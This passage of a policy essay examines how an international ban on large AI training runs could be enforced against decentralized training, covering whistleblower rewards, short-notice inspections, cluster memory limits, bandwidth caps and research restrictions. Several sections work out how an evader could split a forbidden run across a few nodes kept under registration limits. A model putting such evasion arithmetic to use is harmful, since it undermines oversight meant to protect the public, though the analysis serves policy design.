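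The act would do less for a ban than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose from several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Congress wrote the act to catch smuggling, and it covers only chips in foreign countries. Most of the world's supply is in American data centers, and a ban would need the same checks on those chips.

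### People who might report a run

Rahman would reward the people who set up and maintain the nodes if they report an illegal run. This needs no new technology and would cover chips already in use. Any rule that forces an evader to use more nodes also increases the number of potential informants.

Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same approach to violations of chip export controls and allow anonymous reporting. Rahman says the Senate has passed it. The act would not cover illegal training runs, and he proposes a parallel program for those.

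A reward set as a percentage of the penalty will attract informants only if the penalty is large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. If the penalty for an illegal run were $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows, an informant would receive between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. A ban that relied on rewards would need much higher fines, or a reward fund that didn't depend on fines.

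Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. They explain that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only people who reported violations of the law, which did not help employees worried about risks that weren't illegal. A ban would solve this problem for training runs above the threshold, because anyone who reported one would be reporting a crime.

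Rahman rates whistleblower programs low against states because one country's program can't easily reach people who work on another country's secret project. Those people would have to contact a foreign authority, probably at great personal risk, and might have no way to leave. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. Even assuming that the violator is a well-resourced state, they expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective, since both have strong precedents. Interviews would help only if the state let inspectors talk to the right people.

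### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects. Rahman considers such visits especially useful against scattered runs, because evidence at one node may lead to the others. He warns against raiding nodes one at a time. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let a run continue after losing some of its nodes, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

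As a precedent, he says the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen was the yearly maximum for each side under the New START treaty, and the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections still show that rivals can accept frequent visits to their most sensitive sites for years.

New START is a less helpful precedent for finding hidden nodes. Its inspectors chose from a list of bases that each side had declared, and checked whether the weapons there matched the declaration. The equivalent under a ban would be a surprise visit to a registered data center. Undeclared chips could be in any office, warehouse or home, so in practice inspectors would depend on an informant, a missing chip or an intelligence report to know where to look.

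Short notice matters in either case. Rehman objects to the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

Inspections get a medium rating against both private actors and states. A company can't refuse entry to its own government, but inspectors have to find the company first. A state can delay or refuse inspections, although the other parties would learn something from a refusal.

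### How the risk of discovery grows with the network

Rahman's argument that every extra node makes a run harder to hide is much stronger for large networks than for small ones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each node has the same chance, p, of exposing the run before it finishes, and that the nodes are independent. The chance that at least one of n nodes does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to four of the runs in Rahman's analysis. The values of p are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

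| Run | Nodes | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 46% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even a small chance of detection at each node makes discovery of the two largest runs likely. The two-node run has so few nodes that their number adds almost nothing to the risk, and discovery depends almost entirely on how well the authorities watch each one. Rahman's proposed memory limit wouldn't change this, because a node of sixteen H100s is exactly at the limit.

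In April, MIRI wrote that a scattered run would need "tens of thousands of nodes", so an evader could never be sure that everyone involved would keep quiet. Rahman's later paper does not support that figure. His largest network has fewer than 5,000 nodes, and the cheapest one that breaks the draft agreement has two. A small team that could run one secret site could probably run both.

The money spent on a small run is equally easy to miss. Rahman says financial investigators would easily notice a private company spending $441 million on a Llama-scale network. The two-node run costs $1.6 million, about three times what a well-funded university lab might spend on its cluster in MIRI's example. An auditor would need some other reason to question a purchase of that size.

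Finishing a run faster wouldn't help an evader much. Halving the time takes at least twice as many nodes, because the run still requires the same number of operations. If the risk of detection depends on the number of nodes multiplied by how long they run, it stays about the same or rises slightly, because a larger network wastes more computation.

The calculation also assumes that each node's chance of being found is independent of the others', which is least realistic when a state runs them. A government can put all its nodes on military land, staff them with people who have security clearances, and punish anyone who talks. Six hundred such nodes may be hardly more exposed than one, because the same guards and secrecy laws protect them all. A defector who knew about the whole program could still reveal all of it, but the same is true of a secret program at one site.

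Rahman concedes that no single measure he proposes would defeat a determined state, but argues that together they would make covert runs detectable again. This is more plausible for a run with hundreds of nodes than for one at the Strict Threshold, for which a state needs fewer than a hundred chips. Rahman rates no measure higher than medium against states. To detect the smaller run, foreign governments would have to rely mostly on their own spies, or on having counted that state's chips before it decided to cheat.

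## How far the rules must reach into ordinary computing

Every measure against decentralized training applies a ban to more machines or more people. The rules could stop at large data centers, or extend to single AI servers, workstations and consumer graphics cards, household internet use, and research. Mueller expected AI governance to spread to nearly all computing. Scher and colleagues want to leave ordinary computers alone, and their draft agreement sets very different requirements at each level.

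| Level | What the draft agreement asks |
|---|---|
| Large data centers | Registration and continuous on-site monitoring |
| Single AI servers | The same, for any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Workstations and consumer graphics cards | States try to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent |
| Household internet use | Nothing |
| Research and publication | Supervision of some AI research and a ban on other research |

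The draft restricts trade in ordinary chips. Members could not sell any chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process to a non-member country unless the coalition authorized and tracked the sale. Manufacturers began using processes finer than 28 nanometers more than a decade ago, so the rule covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Sales between members would remain unrestricted, so people in member countries would notice nothing, but a country that refused to join could have trouble importing chips for any kind of computer.

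### What a limit on speed leaves out

The original cluster limit counts only computing speed, but a node's memory determines how large a model it can train. NVIDIA's older A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100 but can have the same 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Fifty such A100s would fall under the original limit, with a combined speed of 15.8 H100-equivalents, but would have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, about three times as much as sixteen H100s.

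The runs in Rahman's analysis use roughly 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. At that rate, 16 H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters, and 50 A100s can hold one of 250 billion. An evader with the A100s therefore wastes less computation on overtraining a small model.

MIRI amended the definition in April 2026. A cluster now needs registration if it exceeds sixteen H100s in either speed or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman lists nine types of node that fit just under the speed limit, but six of them exceed the memory limit.

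According to MIRI's post, the change forces an evader to use five times as many nodes and nearly doubles the cost of a frontier-scale run. Rahman's later paper also says five times as many nodes, for a model of equal quality, but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run at 10^25 FLOP. That would raise the price of the hardware from $31 million to about $46 million. The arithmetic for A100s gives a figure between the two. The memory limit cuts a node from 50 chips to 16, so with five times as many nodes the evader needs:

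(5 × 16) ÷ 50 = 1.6 times as many chips

The evader pays about 60% more and must maintain machines at five times as many sites. The extra sites matter more than the extra cost, because each one needs people who might reveal the operation.

Many evaders would escape both effects. The amendment would not affect the two-node run at the Strict Threshold or the two largest runs in Rahman's analysis, all of which use sixteen H100s per node. With connections of 300 megabits per second instead of 100, the cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP has 23 nodes of sixteen H100s and costs $18.6 million, so the amendment adds nothing to the price, although the evader gets a weaker model, with an effective compute of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.4 × 10^24. The amendment mainly affects medium-sized runs over ordinary connections. Rahman rates it as moderately effective against both private actors and states.

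The amendment would also treat American and Chinese chips differently, which could be awkward in a treaty led by the United States and China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and a speed of about 0.6 H100-equivalents. Under the original definition, an owner could keep 26 of them unregistered. Under the amended definition, an owner could keep only 10, with a combined speed of about 6 H100-equivalents, but could still keep 16 H100s.

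### Whether a standard server exceeds the limit

Rahman says the amendment imposes "minimal collateral burden" because common machines have far less memory than the limit. His examples include research workstations with four to eight chips and standard AI servers, which he puts at 640 gigabytes. He also says only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would need registration, which contradicts the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

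The figure of 640 gigabytes is right for a server with eight H100s, but newer servers have much more memory. NVIDIA lists its current eight-chip server, the DGX B300, at 2.1 terabytes. AMD's eight-chip MI300X system has 1.5 terabytes, and its newer MI355X system has 2.3. NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, will have 288 gigabytes each, according to the company's preliminary figures.

| Eight-chip server | Accelerator memory | Speed in H100-equivalents | Limits exceeded |
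|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 640 GB | 8 | Neither |
| AMD MI300X | 1,500 GB | 10.6 | Memory only |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,100 GB | About 18 | Both |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2,304 GB | About 32 | Both |

One standard server can now exceed the limit, so the claim of minimal burden is out of date. The amendment is only partly responsible, because the original speed limit already covered a server with eight B300s. The amendment adds the MI300X server and reduces the number of B300s an owner may keep unregistered from seven to four. It changes nothing for Rubin, because four Rubin chips already slightly exceed the speed limit, with only 1,152 gigabytes of memory. The amendment's memory rule therefore matters most for older NVIDIA chips and some chips from other makers.

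This would hardly affect households, since a DGX B300 draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as eleven average homes. The burden would fall on universities, hospitals and small companies, which would have to move even a single new server to a declared facility and use it remotely. Many organizations already rent remote computing power, but some keep their own machines because they don't want sensitive data to leave the building.

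Workstations are closer to the limit than Rahman suggests. NVIDIA's 2026 DGX Station, a desktop machine, has 252 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*. Five have a total of 1,260 gigabytes, and six have 1,512. Six would stay just under the speed limit, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. But the draft treats chips in the same location as one cluster, so the amendment would require a laboratory with six of these desktops to register them.

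The wording is also unclear about gaming hardware. Rahman exempts rendering farms because their graphics cards use a cheaper type of memory than AI chips do. The amended definition, however, refers to "accelerator memory" in general, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can repurpose for AI. If the cheaper memory counts, an animation studio with 54 cards of 24 gigabytes each would be over the limit. Negotiators could exempt such cards by counting only high-bandwidth memory. But contributors used mostly consumer cards to train Pluralis-8B, so the exemption would leave out hardware already used for decentralized training.

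### Smaller clusters

Lowering the cluster limit is the most direct response to scattered training. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a version of the treaty. A note there describes sixteen H100-equivalents as probably safe for some time, but twice the eight that the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also mention eight as a possible revision, although smaller clusters are harder to find.

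A limit of eight H100s per node would change little at the Strict Threshold, because an evader could divide the same 32 H100s among four nodes instead of two. The 32 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in two years, so the run could lose more than a third of its computation to the inefficiency of distributed training and still exceed 10^24. A node of eight H100s can hold a model of about 46 billion parameters, which would be overtrained but usable.

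A limit of one H100-equivalent would do much more. A single H100 has enough memory to train a model of fewer than six billion parameters, so the evader would have to split a larger model across nodes, as Pluralis and Macrocosmos have done. Rahman's factors suggest how much this would cost. His 34-node run keeps 37% of its computation useful, and his cautious figure for splitting a model is 56%:

0.37 × 0.56 ≈ 0.21

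At that rate, a run at the Strict Threshold would need about a hundred single-chip nodes for two years, instead of two sixteen-chip nodes. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a very low limit would make the run more expensive and much easier to discover. Such a limit would also apply to any researcher with a DGX Station, and inspectors would have to account for every AI chip in private hands. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of all such chips and sales, but left it out because they expected few loose chips to remain once states had cataloged the clusters.

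One argument that the existing limit is already too strict has two weaknesses. It relies on the calculation that sixteen H100s, at 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, would need about 2,000 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the draft's threshold is 500 times lower than that. It also assumes that each cluster works alone, while low-communication training allows clusters to be combined.

Controls inside chips could replace a low cluster limit. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block would count down an allowance of computation and check for a license before the chip could continue. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for controls against a determined adversary. Controls inside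 chips would let people keep their machines at home or in the office. But if the controls had to cover gaming cards too, millions of people would own computers that worked only with an authority's permission.

### Household internet use

Governments could also cap the bandwidth that scattered runs depend on. Rahman rates caps as highly effective against private actors, because slower links make a run much more expensive, but he expects them to have little effect on states. He rejects them because he considers the burden on everyone else "extreme". An operator with hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each site can easily pay for a better connection, and regulators could not audit every broadband customer, so the cap would have to apply to ordinary homes and be set far below the speeds they have now.

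Even a severe cap would fail at the Strict Threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, a compressed update is about 1.9 gigabytes. At one megabit per second, too slow for most online video, sending it takes:

(1.9 × 10^9 × 8) ÷ 10^6 ≈ 15,200 seconds, or about 4.2 hours

Two nodes could complete about 4,150 such exchanges in two years if they kept training while the data traveled. With four million tokens in each batch, they would take about 145 training steps between exchanges. In Google DeepMind's tests on a small model, increasing the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%, so an interval of 145 should do little harm. Even severe restrictions on everyone's internet access would therefore not prevent the smallest forbidden run.

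Bandwidth limits make more sense inside declared data centers, where inspectors control the cables. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition restrict the links between chips there, because training with the methods of 2025 needed far more bandwidth than running a finished model. Low-communication training makes these limits less effective too. In Rahman's simulations, 82% of the computation is still useful when nodes of sixteen H100s are linked at one gigabit per second. Inspectors would have to set the limit much lower, perhaps at ten megabits per second, where the same target of 10^25 FLOP requires $2.8 billion of hardware. A link that slow could still carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, but it would seriously hamper services that handle images or video.

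Traffic inspection would also affect every household, and it would probably find very little, for the reasons given earlier. Rahman rates the burden as medium, which seems low for permanent surveillance of a whole population's connections. Barnett would consider inspection only if a memory limit proved insufficient. His alternative is to leave the search to intelligence agencies, which can concentrate on people they already suspect.

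### What happens as training methods improve

Any fixed limit weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. To keep the same protection, states would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit must fall from sixteen H100-equivalents to one after:

T = ln(16) ÷ ln(g)

That is 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about two and a half years, for g = 3, and about a year and a half for g = 6. The draft agreement uses the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. Rahman assumes only 1.5-fold under a ban that partly succeeds in slowing research.

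| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the limit must be 8 | Until it must be 1 | Until it must be 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 8 months | 1.2 years |

A good gaming card is faster than a tenth of an H100, so by the last column the rules would have reached consumer computers.

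The table assumes that the limit has no safety margin at the start. If a dangerous model would take far more computation to train than the draft allows, states could leave the limit unchanged for a while, though even a large margin would not last long.

Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 66 times the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, developers could match GPT-5 within the threshold after 3.8 years, and if it falls by a factor of six, after 2.3 years. Without limits on research, the draft would therefore permit new models as capable as GPT-5 well before the end of the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

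Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, because a jump could make a limit useless without warning. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computation, in which case the draft's limits would offer little protection.

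### Restricting research instead of computers

Scher and colleagues conclude that states must restrict research, because otherwise they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that such monitoring is feasible and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but present them as necessary.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

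- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs;
- distributed or decentralized training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips; and
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

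The coalition would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, or banned. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modeling, would remain legal.

These rules don't burden the owners of ordinary computers, but they restrict what people may study and tell one another. Someone could legally own an unregistered gaming card and still break the law by publishing a better way to train on it. This is less intrusive for most people than having their computers inspected, but it is more intrusive for researchers than a hardware rule. Mueller's objection about free expression applies fully here.

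Useful work would be hard to separate from forbidden work. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep large runs going when chips fail, but it also helps a run scattered across many sites survive the loss of a node. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that organizations such as hospitals could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Both methods also help people train models outside a single large facility, so the coalition's officials would have to decide whether to permit each one. The ban on more efficient chips would also make permitted AI services use more electricity than they otherwise might.

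Scher and colleagues point to American laws as precedents for controlling research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the US government sued The Progressive to stop the magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also used arms-export rules to hold back the private development of cryptography until 1996. Almost all internet traffic is now encrypted, which is one reason providers could see so little of a scattered training run. This history suggests that research controls can delay a technology, but the delay may not last.

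At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA because they shared a fear of what the experiments might release. AI researchers are more divided about superintelligence, so a ban would need stronger enforcement. Scher and colleagues suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

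They concede that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of ten people or fewer, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence to arrive soon. To anyone who doubts that, the draft's rules would take away some freedom now to prevent a loss that may never happen.

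### Whether states could enforce a research ban

The ban would first have to cover the right people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that do similar work. States could also pay researchers to work on other things, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did for Soviet nuclear scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills.

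The rules would have to reach well beyond the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Small companies such as Pluralis, Macrocosmos and Prime Intellect have done much of the work on decentralized training, so officials who watched only the largest developers would miss it.

Compute limits would do little to stop this kind of research because the experiments are small. Charles and colleagues based most of their scaling laws for DiLoCo on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The largest of those runs took:

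6 × (2.4 × 10^9) × (48 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the Monitored Threshold, and sixteen H100s could finish it in about half a day. Testing whether a method still works in much larger models takes more computation. The chip rules alone would therefore slow progress somewhat, but they would slow research on scattered training less than research that needs the largest models.

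Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of a classified research program too. Even if no such program existed, other states would want proof. He is somewhat reassured by the small number of leading researchers, because it would be easy to notice if they disappeared into a secret program. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

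A research ban also cannot withdraw methods that are already published. These include DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and the methods for splitting a model, which are enough for a run at the Strict Threshold. The ban could only prevent scattered training from getting cheaper.

The draft aims to stop progress completely. Rahman's assumption that it would continue at 1.5-fold a year has a consequence that he doesn't discuss. Over twenty years it would multiply training efficiency by:

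1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

To keep the same protection, states would have to lower a cluster limit of sixteen H100-equivalents to about 0.005, far less than the computing power of a gaming card. Research restrictions that work only this well would delay the need to monitor consumer computers by several years, but a two-decade halt would still require it eventually. To avoid it, states would have to nearly stop progress or end the halt sooner.

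### When restraint would no longer be feasible

In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computation would stop working altogether. He also counts models that could help build a dangerous successor as dangerous, so the limits could fail before any model was dangerous by itself.

Models that already exist could force the rules to reach single servers even sooner. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest openly released models at around one terabyte. An unregistered cluster can have up to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is enough to hold such a model. If someone released a dangerous model of that size, the memory limit would not stop people from running it. States would then have to monitor what people did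 with single servers, and even that might fail because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

AI that could do AI research would also undermine the restrictions on researchers. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, as Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence development much. Models have become far more capable since then, and Barnett notes that companies are racing to automate AI research. If a permitted model could find better training methods, interviewing human researchers would not reveal the work, so states would have to restrict what people could ask the model to do.

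Barnett thinks states could repair failures in chip monitoring and might, with difficulty, recover from advances in distributed training or the spread of untracked chips. But he considers better algorithms and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy a published method or a model's parameters.

Nobody knows how close any of these points is, so Barnett recommends acting early. His immediate proposals, which would fall mainly on chip makers, data centers and AI companies, include tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing better monitoring and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These steps would preserve the option of a ban without restricting household computers or research. The same uncertainty makes the case for stricter measures harder to judge. For example, it is hard to show that a ban on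 publishing a training method goes too far without knowing when the method becomes too dangerous to publish.
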